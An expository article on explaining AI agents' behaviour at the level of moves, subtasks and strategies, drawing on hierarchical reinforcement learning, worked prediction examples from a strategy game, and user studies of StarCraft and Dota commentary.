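# Explaining AI decisions at the level of moves, tactics and strategies

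## What moves, tactics and strategies are, and how an explanation can miss the level a user needs

Explainable artificial intelligence is research aimed at making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use, build or supervise them. Much of the early work dealt with systems that make one decision at a time, such as a neural network that labels a photograph. An agent instead chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Agents include game-playing programs, rescue robots, and software assistants that work through a task over dozens of steps.

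Explanation methods designed for single decisions work poorly for agents. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, gives the example of feature attribution, which marks the parts of an input that led a network to its output. Applied to an agent, it can show which features of the situation led to a particular action, but not how that action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent will handle the consequences.

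Anyone explaining an agent must choose whether to describe a single action, a bounded piece of work that takes many actions, or the overall plan. The size of the unit they choose is the explanation's granularity. The choice matters because a person who hears about only one of these can misjudge what the agent will do next, even if everything they heard was true.

### A strategy game as the example

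In a strategy game between two sides, each side starts with a base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals, which the side spends on buildings and soldiers, and a side wins by destroying the other's bases. An AI agent plays one side. Its strategy, or overall plan, is to win by out-producing its opponent, building the larger economy first and the larger army later.

To get there, the agent expands by founding a second base near fresh minerals, scouts to find out what the opponent is building, and defends. Each of these is a subtask, a bounded piece of work with its own goal. A subtask takes several moves. A move is a single action, such as sending a worker east, placing a building, or ordering one soldier to the top of a ramp. For a software assistant, a move might be one call to a search tool.

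A tactic is the way the agent carries out a subtask in a particular situation. When the subtask is to defend its base, for example, the agent may wall off the entrance against a few fast raiders, or pull its soldiers back behind turrets against a slower, heavier force.

The strategy includes the subtasks, their order, and what makes the agent switch between them. This agent expands by default, but it defends whenever its scouts see an early army. The moment when the scouts could report an army is a decision point, a point at which the agent could have switched to a different subtask. Decision points are much rarer than moves and don't stand out on the screen, so a spectator can easily miss one.

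Moves, tactics and strategies all come from the agent's policy, the rule, often learned, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the policy is a function, written π. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state of the world, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action available in that state. Neither definition includes subtasks or strategies. A learned policy can produce play that fits "expand unless an army shows up" without containing that rule in any form a person could read. The strategy is then an observer's description of the policy's behaviour, and it may be wrong.

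Some agents do have the levels built in. According to the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the policy into a library of sub-policies, each governing a stretch of time, and a mechanism that determines how the agent invokes them. In the most widely adopted version, each unit is called an option and has three parts: a policy for acting, an initiation function that governs when the option can start, and a termination function that governs when it stops. For "defend", the policy would place turrets and move soldiers, the initiation function would make the option available once enemy soldiers are in sight, and the termination function would end it when the attackers are gone. The mechanism above the options chooses between defending and expanding, so one would look there for the switching rule.

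### Other words for the same things

Terms vary across the literature. The subtask in the game example may be called a skill, option, subgoal, abstract task or intent, and "tactic" can mean either the subtask or the way it is done. From here on, a subgoal is the condition that a subtask aims at (a working second base), the subtask is the work of getting there, and "tactic" refers only to the way that work is done.

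The word "level" is also ambiguous. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) offers explanations at three levels of abstraction, and the user picks one. BDI (belief, desire and intention) is an architecture in which the program keeps explicit records of what the agent believes and aims at. The implementation level is for developers, the design level for designers and the domain level for end users, though the prototype so far covers only the first two. These levels differ in vocabulary and audience, so a developer and a designer could get different explanations of the same single action, one in terms of the programming language and the other in terms of an intention that arose from a goal. Granularity here means the size of the thing explained, regardless of who is asking.

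### How an explanation misses the question

Suppose the agent sends a worker east, and a person watching asks why. One answer is that this move scored highest of all those available. That is accurate but close to useless, because the worker could be going east to found a base or to look for enemy soldiers, and the score doesn't distinguish between these two subtasks. The viewer still doesn't know what the worker will do when it arrives, or that the agent is trying to win on production and would abandon the trip if an army appeared.

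The opposite sort of answer, that the agent is playing for a long game, is also accurate. She will reasonably conclude that the agent is about to expand, since players with that strategy tend to do so. But the scouts have just seen an early army, and the agent's next moves will all go into defence. She had no list of subtasks and no rule for switching between them, so she assumed the most typical behaviour.

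Both answers are cases of granularity mismatch, an explanation at a level that doesn't answer the user's question. A better answer, not much longer, would be that the agent is sending the worker to found a second base because it plans to out-produce its opponent, and that it will drop the expansion and defend if its scouts see an early army. This is a *hierarchical explanation*, which links moves to subtasks and subtasks to a strategy. It is easy to write here only because the example includes the rule for when the agent switches plans, whereas with a learned policy somebody has to find that rule first.

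In the 2020 position paper *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers described the same double problem for agents that plan by searching through possible futures. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess tutor recommends a move that puts pressure on the opponent's rook. Explaining how the tutor plays chess in general would not help the student, and Baier and Kaisers call explanations of an entire policy "too abstract or too verbose" for such cases. Highlighting the upper left corner of the board as the most relevant input would not help either. In the other example, if the human supervisor of a robot in a partially collapsed building learns only that moving left gives an 11% higher probability of clearing the first floor within ten minutes, she still doesn't know how the robot plans to clear it. Both users need an explanation at roughly the level of a subtask.

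The chess student in their paper also asks why the two of them have stopped pressing the rook and turned to controlling the centre. Neither a score for the current move nor a general account of the tutor's style answers this question about a decision point. In 2026, Baier and colleagues still listed explaining such changes of plan as an open question.

One response is to let the user ask follow-up questions. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, built tools for this in programs that play the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough. The programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations of the game. A player can ask why the program recommends a move or prefers it to another, and then step forward through the futures the program considered. The tools draw on two ideas from earlier planning research: that people naturally read a plan as a set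 of "abstract tasks (or subgoals)", and that a system should present its policy at a high level and go into detail as required. But the tools explain one decision at a time, and Baier and Kaisers leave longer stretches of play and tests with users to future work.

These arguments rest on imagined cases and prototypes, which make the mismatch plausible but don't show how often it affects real users. Low-level explanations are also not always bad, because the right level depends on the user's question. A developer who suspects that a network is reacting to the score counter in the corner of the screen wants the same highlighting that is useless to the chess student. A spectator who arrives halfway through a match may only want to hear "it's playing for a long game".

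### Local explanations and strategy summaries

Researchers more often distinguish between local and global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one decision in one situation, while a global explanation conveys the whole policy (*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, 2025). A common kind of global explanation is the strategy summary, which describes the agent's general behaviour, often through chosen example situations.

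HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm from 2018, is a typical way of choosing which states to show a user. It extracts the important states from traces, which are recorded sequences of the agent's steps. *I Don't Think So* (2021) explains that a state is important if the decision there substantially affects how well the agent does. The algorithm also includes the states just before and after each important one, so the user sees a short clip rather than a single frame.

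Whether an explanation is local or global does not determine whether it describes moves or strategy. "It sent the worker east to found a base, because it plans to out-produce its opponent" is a local explanation that mentions the strategy. A set of HIGHLIGHTS clips is a global explanation that shows only moves, so the viewer has to work out the subtasks herself. If none of the clips comes from a game with an early attack, she never sees the agent switch to defence. A related weakness, noted in *I Don't Think So*, is that two agents that act alike in the important states may get similar summaries even when their overall ability differs greatly.

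In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorted more than 250 papers published up to 2024 by whether they explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a particular action in a given situation. Policies account for 176 entries and actions for 85, with some papers appearing more than once, but only 13 papers explain sequences. Six of those 13 compare what the agent did with an alternative course of events, and four identify the elements of a sequence that mattered most for the result.

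A sequence is the closest of these targets to a subtask, but the two don't always match, because a stretch of recorded play can begin in the middle of an expansion and end in the middle of a defence. The survey also includes work on subtasks under its other headings. It lists twenty papers on hierarchical policies under policy explanation, but only twelve of those focus on interpretability, since hierarchical learning was originally meant to improve performance. It lists a method that groups an agent's possible future states into sub-goals under action explanation. The small number of sequence papers therefore understates the work on intermediate levels, though there still seems to be little of it compared with the rest. The survey also gives little guidance on which level to choose, because only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within the field compare their explanations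 with those of another method.

### Why prediction matters to someone relying on an agent

Relying on an agent requires predicting what it will do. If the viewer commanded her own soldiers on the agent's side and expected it to expand, she would march them east to protect the new base. If the agent instead pulled its forces home to defend, her soldiers would be guarding an empty field while the attack landed elsewhere. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* that deeper explanations would correct people's expectations of AI systems and help them decide when to override a system and when to trust it.

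Her expectation comes from her mental model, the picture of the agent that she has built up and uses to predict it. The term comes from psychology, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) cites Johnson-Laird's 1983 definition of a mental model as an internal representation of external reality that people construct to understand and reason about the world. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) counts the person's model of the agent's goals and capabilities among the things that matter for working with an AI system.

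A mental model can be good in one part and poor in another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reviews experiments with cooperative games that separated people's beliefs about an agent's knowledge, its local behaviour and its global behaviour. It also cites evidence that people can predict an agent's local behaviour and that they base their initial estimates on their own abilities. Perhaps the viewer here does something similar, and assumes the agent will expand because she would expand in this position.

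Her mental model can also be wrong because the explanation was wrong. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the behaviour, and a fluent explanation may not be very faithful. Dazeley and colleagues discuss a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving car and list explanations such a car might give, including that it believed the pedestrian was giving way. According to preliminary findings they cite, however, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake, but the car's emergency braking was off. An insurer or passenger who accepted the explanation about giving way would misjudge when the car is safe.

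The most direct check on a mental model is a prediction test, which asks users what the agent will do next and scores their answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a less direct check, which asks users which goal an agent is pursuing. The researchers encode several goals as reward functions and train a separate agent on each. They then show the user a state with an explanation, and compare the user's answer with the goal the agent was trained on. This test has an objectively right answer. But in the strategy game, the viewer who had heard that the agent was playing for a long game could name its goal correctly and still predict an expansion just as the agent turned to defend.

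## Why one level of explanation leaves future actions open

The viewer who predicted an expansion just as the agent turned to defend had heard a true account of its strategy, but that strategy fits many different games. An agent can "build the larger economy first" by founding three bases in a row, or by founding one, fighting off an attack and only then founding another. If the agent takes up five subtasks in a game and can choose each time between expanding, scouting and defending, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences. Even if the strategy rules out every sequence without an expansion, 211 remain, and the agent can carry out each subtask through many different moves.

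### Plans and behaviours

Researchers in automated planning distinguish a plan from a behaviour, which is one particular run of events. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) write in *Explicability?* that a plan can be seen as a set of constraints on behaviour, leaving open the candidate behaviours that satisfy them.

Their paper also distinguishes explicable plans from predictable ones. A plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is predictable if few ways of completing it remain, given the goal and what the observer has seen so far. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid towards a known goal and can't go backwards. Several routes are explicable because they would look sensible to an observer, but only one is predictable after the first step, because it leaves a single possible continuation.

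An account of the strategy can also leave the next action open. A viewer who knows that the agent's strategy is to out-produce its opponent can make sense of expanding, scouting for threats or defending existing bases. She could find every action in a match reasonable without having predicted any of them. Conversely, a commentator who announces that the agent is about to pull its workers off the minerals makes that move predictable without making it any less strange.

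Chakraborti and colleagues use a third term, legibility, for behaviour that reduces the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. In these terms, the agent was legible but not predictable to the viewer who could name its goal.

### What an option specifies

The option, the unit of hierarchical reinforcement learning, makes it possible to say exactly what each level leaves out. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined it within a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP the agent observes a state s from a set S at each time step and picks an action a from a set A. The environment then returns a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

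- I ⊆ S is the initiation set, the states in which the option may start.
- π : S × A → [0, 1] is the policy the agent follows while the option runs.
- β : S⁺ → [0, 1] is the termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. S⁺ is S plus the state that ends the whole episode.

At each step of the option, the agent draws an action from π and the environment moves to a new state. The option then ends with the probability that β assigns to that state; otherwise, it continues to the next step.

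Sutton and colleagues call the rule that picks the next option a policy over options and write it μ. If the agent in the strategy game contains such a rule, μ is its strategy. There can be more or fewer than three levels, because a single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, and options can select other options. *ReCode* (2025), a method for language-model agents, also treats plans as high-level actions, with "prepare breakfast" coarser than "cook eggs", which is coarser than "crack egg".

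Together, μ and the options determine which single action the agent takes at each step. Even if μ and every option depend only on the current state, the combined rule usually depends on earlier events too, because they affect which option is running. The agent can therefore make different moves from two identical positions on the screen, with the same worker in the same place, because it is expanding in one and scouting in the other. Even a viewer who can see the entire map needs to know which option is running to predict the next move.

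Knowing the option isn't enough to predict the next action either, since the option's policy π also takes the state as an input. The end of a subtask can be hard to predict too. Some options time out after a fixed period, so a viewer who arrives late can't tell how long the current one has left. Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better than planned by interrupting an option before it terminates. When that happens, a viewer who has heard only that the agent "will work on the second base until it is finished" would wrongly expect it to continue.

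Some language-model agents are now built with the same structure. In *StraTA* (2026), the agent reads the task description and writes a short plan in ordinary language before it acts. The plan then stays fixed, and the agent generates every action from both the plan and the current state. A user who reads the plan sees the text the agent is working from, which isn't possible with most strategy explanations. But she can't work out the next action without also knowing the state.

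### Putting numbers on the strategy game

Suppose that at a decision point the agent expands next 50% of the time, scouts 30% of the time and defends 20% of the time. Each of these subtasks can begin with any of four equally likely moves, and no two subtasks share a first move. The user knows all of these frequencies.

A user who knows only the strategy does best by always guessing "expand" as the subtask, which is right 50% of the time. To guess the next move, she must also pick one of the four moves that can begin an expansion, so she is right 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time. If she knows which subtask the agent has just started, she only has to choose among four moves, and her accuracy rises to 25%.

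Now suppose she learns the switching rule instead, which is that the agent defends exactly when it sees an early army. The agent sees one in 20% of cases, and she can see it too. When there is an early army, she guesses "defend" and is always right. Otherwise her best guess is still "expand", which is right in 50% of all cases. In total, she names the right subtask in 0.2 + 0.5 = 70% of cases and the right move in 0.7 × 0.25 = 17.5%.

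| What the user knows, besides the frequencies | Next subtask | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy only | 50% | 12.5% |
| The strategy and the rule for defending | 70% | 17.5% |
| The subtask the agent has just taken up | already known | 25% |

The rule is more valuable than the averages show. A user who knows only the strategy never predicts a defence, so she is wrong in every early attack, when a wrong guess does her the most harm. The whole gain of 20 percentage points comes from those cases.

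The calculation assumes that users know the frequencies of the three subtasks, which real users don't. Someone who thinks the subtasks are equally likely and picks one at random will be right a third of the time. Someone who has just watched the agent lose a base, and expects it to defend from now on, will be right 20% of the time. The figures in the table are the best anyone could do with the information, and don't measure how well people predict in practice.

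*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this kind of upper bound to evaluate explanations. Its benchmark is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees all the features of the situation. The theoretic value of an explanation is that benchmark minus the score the same decision-maker would expect from background frequencies alone. In the strategy game, if the presence of an army is the only relevant feature, the value for predicting the next subtask is 70% − 50%, or 20 percentage points.

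That framework implies, a little oddly, that the ideal decision-maker doesn't need the explanation. She already knows how armies relate to defences, so she only needs to see the army. Explanations help people because people fail to work out what the information in front of them implies. This seems right for the viewer, who could see the army on the screen all along but didn't know what it meant for the agent's next subtask.

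### From a move back to its purpose

The assumption that no two subtasks share a first move was also optimistic. Suppose that "send a worker east" is one of the four first moves for both expanding and scouting. The agent then makes this move in 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 20% of cases, and it is expanding in 12.5 of those 20 percentage points. A viewer who sees the worker leave can therefore be only 62.5% confident that the agent is expanding.

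The same problem arises with human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who moves her head and may be indicating agreement or shaking an insect off her ear. Philosophers disagree about whether the movement and the agreeing are two actions or one action under two descriptions. On either view, a description of the movement alone leaves out what most onlookers want to know, which is whether she was agreeing.

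Action identification theory, from psychology, deals with how people choose among such descriptions. Someone who sees a person ring a doorbell can call it "moving a finger" or "seeing if anyone is home". The lower-level description covers how the person acts, and the higher-level one why. Vallacher and Wegner developed the theory in the 1980s, mainly to explain how people think about their own actions, and later work extended it to observers. *What do I think you're doing?* (2006) reported that people who described someone's action by its high-level effects also tended to credit that person with more intention and thought.

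If that carried over to AI agents, strategy-level explanations might lead users to see more deliberate planning in an agent than there is. But the finding is shaky. FORRT's *What do i think you're doing?*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records one replication attempt, from 2021, with mixed results. The original correlation was 0.3, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.53. The replication found 0.08, with an interval that included zero. The more basic observation, that one act has several correct descriptions, doesn't depend on this correlation.

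People seem to prefer higher-level explanations of behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, draw on work by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others to argue that people tend to look for explanations that describe goals, desires and how an action contributes to them, rather than a list of the features behind a single action. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, imagine a household robot whose owner has asked it to wash a shirt. The robot takes the unwashed shirt out of the washing machine and, when asked why, replies that the shirt was in the washing machine. A more helpful answer would be that the robot is going to soak the shirt in warm water first, to make the dirt easier to remove.

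Giving people the answers they like is risky. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that attributing intentions to an agent whose workings nobody can inspect may be inaccurate and may lead people to deceive themselves. "It went east to found a base" is a useful explanation only if the agent then founds a base, or would have done so if nothing had intervened.

### The question and how far ahead it looks

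The right level of explanation depends on what the user asks. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues separate three questions. An agent working in a kitchen might answer "What do you want to do now?" with "deliver soup". To answer "How do you plan to do it?", it needs to give a series of steps, and to answer "Why would you take this action in this state?", it needs to link one action to a goal.

The right level also depends on how far ahead the user needs to predict. Suppose a user gets one explanation at the start and then guesses each subtask just before the agent starts it, with the frequencies unchanged and each choice independent of the last. If the explanation names only the first subtask, she is certain to get that one right and has a 50% chance on each later one, so she gets the first two right 50% of the time and the first three right 25% of the time. A user who has only the rule for defending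 gets each subtask right with probability 0.7, so she gets two right 49% of the time and three right about 34% of the time. Naming the subtask is therefore much better for one step, the two explanations are almost equal for two, and the rule is better for three or more. A user with both gets all three right 49% of the time, which is a small argument for hierarchical explanations.

These are guesses made as the game unfolds. If the user had to commit before anyone could know whether an army would come, the rule would give her a conditional prediction. That may be what she needs, because someone placing her own soldiers can keep a few near home in case the condition is met.

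Errors also accumulate when a viewer predicts a long stretch one move at a time. A viewer who gets 90% of single moves right, with independent errors, will get twenty in a row right only about 12% of the time. Similarly, the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* notes that agents accumulate less error when they plan with a model of extended behaviours, because it covers the same stretch of time in fewer steps. The overview also suggests that people may be able to follow and correct an agent's reasoning at this more abstract level, but cautions that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret.

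### What detail costs

Every level of explanation leaves something out, but a user may not have the time or attention for all of them, especially in a fast game where she may have only a few seconds. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which states that a message should be just long enough to be informative. They also point out a conflict between accuracy and ease of understanding. The most reliable explanation of a complex model might be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to follow might be a misleading simplification.

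Sakai and colleagues wrote the trade-off down as an optimisation problem. Let E be an explanation, made up of pairs of a state and the action the agent takes there. The aim is to

minimise |E| subject to P(Reach(s_target) | E) > α,

where |E| is the number of pairs, Reach(s_target) is the event of arriving at the target state, and α is how well the person receiving the explanation needs to understand the route. A supervisor who must step in at the right moment would need a higher α than a passer-by. Nobody can solve the problem exactly as it stands, because there is no clear way to measure what a given person has understood. Sakai and colleagues therefore used an approximation, which picks out the states that are hardest to bypass on the way to the target.

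Sakai and colleagues tried this with 60 people and a simulated agent that had to fetch a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. Participants saw either every step of the route, a few subgoals such as getting the key, or steps drawn at random. They then rated whether they could predict the route, whether the explanation was succinct, and how good it was overall. Participants rated the subgoals above the random steps on all three questions, and as more succinct than the full route. But the subgoals averaged only 3.38 out of 5 for predicting the route, and the researchers concluded that a user who wants to understand the entire process should get the whole sequence.

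Overall ratings rose with how well people felt they could predict the route (a correlation of 0.74) and were almost uncorrelated with succinctness (0.08). Succinctness made a difference only for explanations that people already rated 4 or 5 for prediction. Among those, the average overall rating was 4.07 if the explanation was also succinct and 3.23 if it wasn't. This suggests that designers should shorten an explanation only after it tells people what they need to know. However, participants rated their own ability to predict and nobody scored their predictions, so the study can't show how much accuracy they lost with the shorter version.

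An explanation can also be coarse because the model behind it is coarse. Sakai and colleagues generate explanations from a world model, the agent's learned model of how its actions change its surroundings. In a detailed world model, taking the key from the left and taking it from the right are different actions, while in a coarser one both are "taking the key". The researchers suggest giving an agent several world models with different levels of detail, so that it can suit the explanation to the request. The user still has to ask for the right level. The side from which a robot reaches for a key matters to someone standing next to it, but not to someone who only wants to know when the door will open.

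### Explaining play that is better than human

The case for high-level explanation looks strongest when the agent plays better than any person. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game went against centuries of accepted practice. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, argue that ordinary explanation methods are of little use for explaining such a move to an expert. Those methods assume that she understands the problem and can recognise the right action once she sees the reasons. She can't rely on her judgement when the strategy is superhuman, because its advantage may appear long after the decisive action and the position may look worse in the meantime. Explanations are commonly based on a simplified copy of the agent, but they also doubt that such a copy would preserve what makes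 the strategy superhuman.

They call instead for explanations at the level of the domain, in terms that an expert in the game or business would use without knowing any machine learning. They borrow four requirements from scenario planning, a method organisations use to prepare for different futures. An explanation should project future states and events, including competitors' actions; answer "what if" questions; convey the risk from chance or from other players; and indicate how far the agent's model can be trusted in the situation at hand.

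Suppose the agent in the strategy game builds its second base far earlier than any professional would. A projection would help an expert judge whether the plan is sound. It might show that the early base produces more resources than were spent on it within five minutes and leads to an army twice the size of the opponent's.

However, the projection may predict the agent's next subtask no better than the name of the strategy does. If it shows only the most likely future, it shows an expansion, and an expert who relies on it will be right 50% of the time and wrong in every early attack. The "what if" requirement raises this to 70%, because the expert can learn the switching rule by asking what the agent would do if an army appeared. Even then, she can predict only 17.5% of the next moves. This limit matters to an expert who has to move her own soldiers alongside the agent, but hardly to one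 who wants to learn from it or decide whether to adopt its plan.

The need for explanation may also be smaller than Andrulis and colleagues suggest, at least among top players. They quote a leading player of the video game Dota 2 who had lost to OpenAI Five, a team of agents trained by OpenAI. He said that the agents did things nobody had seen before, that human players had since largely copied their style, and that the idea clicked in his head when he saw the agent make a play. He had apparently learned it by watching, without any explanation. A less experienced player would probably take longer to see the point of the play, and may need the explanation much more. Andrulis and colleagues report no experiment on either group, and leave it to future studies to show that experts can benefit from such explanations.

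## How StarCraft commentators explain play and how players judge an AI

An expert may pick up a new strategy just by watching it, but most viewers need someone to explain what is going on. At professional video game tournaments, commentators called shoutcasters explain the play while the game continues, and they have to choose a level of explanation every few seconds. They can name the unit that just moved, say what the player is using it for, or describe the player's plan for the whole game.

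Researchers at Oregon State University studied these commentators to learn how an automatic system might explain an AI agent. They also studied experienced players trying to understand an agent without commentary. They used StarCraft II, which closely resembles the strategy game with the expanding agent. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, while commentators see all of it.

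### Where commentators look

*How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed ten games from professional tournaments in 2016 and 2017. Each game had two commentators, sixteen people in all. The paper uses information foraging theory, which compares a person looking for information to a predator hunting prey. She looks for it in patches, such as a panel on the screen or a corner of the map, and follows cues that suggest what a patch contains. She moves on when she expects another patch to be worth the effort of getting there. Her expectations are often wrong, so a promising cue can lead her to something useless.

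If the theory is right, the explanation a person ends up with depends on how easy it is to find as well as on what she wants to know. A viewer who wants to understand a player's strategy may settle for the name of a unit because she can read it off the screen.

The commentators almost always kept open a list of the units and buildings that each side was producing. They often opened a second list, of all the units each side owned, when armies approached each other. Signs of combat prompted 30 of the 51 visits to that second list. The commentators seldom looked at measures of performance such as income or losses, and when they checked past losses, it was usually just after a fight.

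Commentators switched to a single player's view 36 times, 29 of them to judge what that player's scouting had revealed. Anyone who wants to predict a change of plan needs to know what the player has seen. For example, an agent that defends when its scouts see an early army won't react to an army that only the audience can see.

Even with the whole map available, commentators missed things. In one game, a pair had the camera on a fight at one player's base while a second fight destroyed his opponent's third base. They noticed only later that the base was gone and had to work out what had happened. StarCraft II has a panel for production but none for fights or scouting trips in progress, so commentators can find those only by moving the camera. This made two of the main subtasks harder to follow than some individual moves.

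### What they tell the audience

Dodge and colleagues had 1,024 explanations left after removing the jokes and small talk. They sorted these by the question each one implicitly answered, using question types from earlier research by Brian Lim and Anind Dey and adding one for judgements. The examples here are paraphrases.

| Question answered | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What (anything a player did, or the state of the game) | 595 | The aircraft are moving forward too |
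| What could happen | 376 | They are going to chase those transports away |
| How to (rules, advice, general strategy) | 233 | He should counter-attack right away |
| How good was that action | 112 | That was a very good shot |
| Why did | 27 | Keeping his fourth base let him get his strongest units |
| Why didn't | 6 | The worker left long ago, so this was never going to be an early rush |

The counts add up to more than 1,024 because one explanation could answer several questions. All ten pairs of commentators had similar profiles.

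Only 27 of the 1,024 explanations (under 3%) answered "why did". This surprised the researchers, because Lim and Dey had found that users of context-aware software wanted "why" explanations most, with about 48 of 250 participants (19%) asking for one. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of explanations and the second a share of people.

Commentators talked about strategy as well as moves. The "what" category covers anything about the state of the game, so "he's sending a worker east" and "he's expanding" would both count as "what", although the first names a move and the second a subtask. Much of the commentary about reasons also falls under other headings. One commentator said that when four enemy units are on the other side of the map, a player needs to make more fighters, which means fewer workers. Dodge and colleagues classed this as "how to", but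 it also explains why the player has stopped making workers and gives the audience a rule for switching from workers to fighters that they can apply the next time enemy units appear.

Commentators also combined "what" with "what could happen". One pair said that soldiers were attacking a player's workers and that he needed some units there, leaving knowledgeable listeners to infer that the units would protect the workers. Dodge and colleagues call this satisficing, which means settling for something good enough because the ideal takes too much effort. A full "why" has to connect two moments in time. To explain that a player was about to build air defences because he had seen two enemy aircraft, a commentator had to remember the scouting and link it to the coming purchase while new events appeared on screen.

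### Distance, speed and quantity

The commentators conveyed much of their information about strategy through a few well-chosen adjectives and adverbs. By describing distance, they could tell the audience how aggressive a player was. One commentator pointed out that a player who took the nearer of two sites for a new base would also be close to his opponent and able to harass him. Of the 44 remarks that combined a distance with something a player produces, 27 were about the distance between bases or about travel to or from a base.

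How early a player built something could show where he was putting his resources. "A really quick third" base, five minutes into the game, suggested he was investing in his economy, since he could have spent the same minerals on soldiers. A "very fast" building that unlocks stronger units suggested a different plan. The commentator described one purchase each time, and anyone who knew the normal timing could infer the strategy behind it.

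A newcomer who doesn't know when players normally build a third base couldn't make that inference, and would hear "a really quick third" as a remark about speed. An automatic system that copied the commentators' style would therefore work best for people who already know the game, and might give everyone else only a series of moves.

Commentators were often vague about quantity. One said that a player faced "too much supply", without naming the kinds of units. Commentators gave no exact number in about half their mentions of cheap soldiers, but they mentioned workers 46 times with a number and only 12 times with a vague amount such as "a lot". Dodge and colleagues suggest that cheap soldiers are tedious to count and that one more or less hardly matters. Commentators may have counted workers because workers are important, or because it was convenient, since the screen always shows the number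 of workers and flags their deaths.

The researchers also note that a player can treat many units as a group or as individuals, and they suggest that an explanation system should match whichever the user has in mind. They didn't code the commentary for this distinction. The figures on soldiers and workers fit the idea that experts choose between the two separately for each kind of object, even within one sentence, but don't establish it.

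### Testing why commentators avoid "why"

Commentators may avoid "why" because a well-informed audience can already guess the reasons, viewers can't absorb a long explanation during live play, or commentators can't produce one fast enough. Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021) set out to test these possibilities in *Wait, But Why?* with players of Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a fixed map.

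The researchers recruited 131 players online and kept the results of the 111 who passed their attention checks. Everyone watched the first ten minutes of a professional match with its normal commentary. One group saw only the broadcast. The other two also had a map beside the video, where an icon appeared for each of twelve events, such as a skirmish or the death of a character. Clicking an icon opened a short text. One of these groups read summaries of what the commentators said had happened, while the other read explanations of why it happened, in the words of a highly ranked player whom the researchers had asked to link actions and situations into a causal sequence.

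Afterwards, the participants rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale and answered seven multiple-choice questions about the match.

| Group | Average length of a text | Correct answers (of 7) | Mental effort (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast only | no text | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Broadcast and "what" texts | 21.75 words | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Broadcast and "why" texts | 75.33 words | 4.64 | 6.20 |

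Robertson and colleagues conclude that informed viewers benefit from extra explanations but can't process "why" answers in real time. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Compared with the broadcast-only group, the "what" group remembered significantly more and the "why" group reported significantly more effort. But the "what" and "why" groups didn't differ significantly on either measure. The researchers had predicted that if "why" answers were too demanding, the "what" group would outperform both other groups.

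The "why" texts were also more than three times as long. At 238 words a minute, the average reading speed the researchers cite, reading all twelve would take about 3.8 minutes of a ten-minute video, compared with 1.1 minutes for the "what" texts. Perhaps the extra effort came from having to read so much while watching. If so, a twenty-word "why" might have taken no more effort than a "what" of the same length.

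Every quiz question also asked which player had done something, such as landing the first attack or killing a courier. The researchers chose such questions because only one group had received any "why" information. This was fair to the other groups, but it meant the quiz did not test understanding of why a player had acted, which a "why" text is mainly supposed to provide.

Even the benefit of the "what" texts has more than one possible cause. The broadcast-only group had no map, so the icons may have helped by directing attention to events that later came up in the quiz. The researchers also excluded anyone with a map who had clicked on fewer than half the icons, so the remaining map users may have been more diligent than the broadcast-only group, which had no such check. Greater skill probably doesn't explain the benefit, because the "what" group had the lowest average ranking of the three.

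Robertson and colleagues suggest giving "why" explanations during lulls in the action, when people have attention to spare. They didn't test this, but it seems sensible. It would also fit Lim and Dey's earlier finding that people who received "why" explanations were the best at predicting a system's output, although that system made separate decisions with no time pressure.

### What experienced players ask and what they miss

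People who can pause and rewind a game have no such time limit. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, gave ten pairs of students a recording of a 16-minute professional match and asked them to make sense of one player's decisions. All had played StarCraft, and none was studying computer science. The researchers told them that this player was an AI, still under development, with some flaws. The player was actually human, because no AI at the time played well enough for the study. The participants generally believed the story, and one remarked that an AI player ought to be able to multitask perfectly.

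The pairs asked each other 202 questions as they watched. Of these, 148 (73%) were "what" questions, 16 were about what could happen, and only 21 (10%) were about why the player did or didn't do something. So demand for "why" also looks low, even among people who could take as long as they liked.

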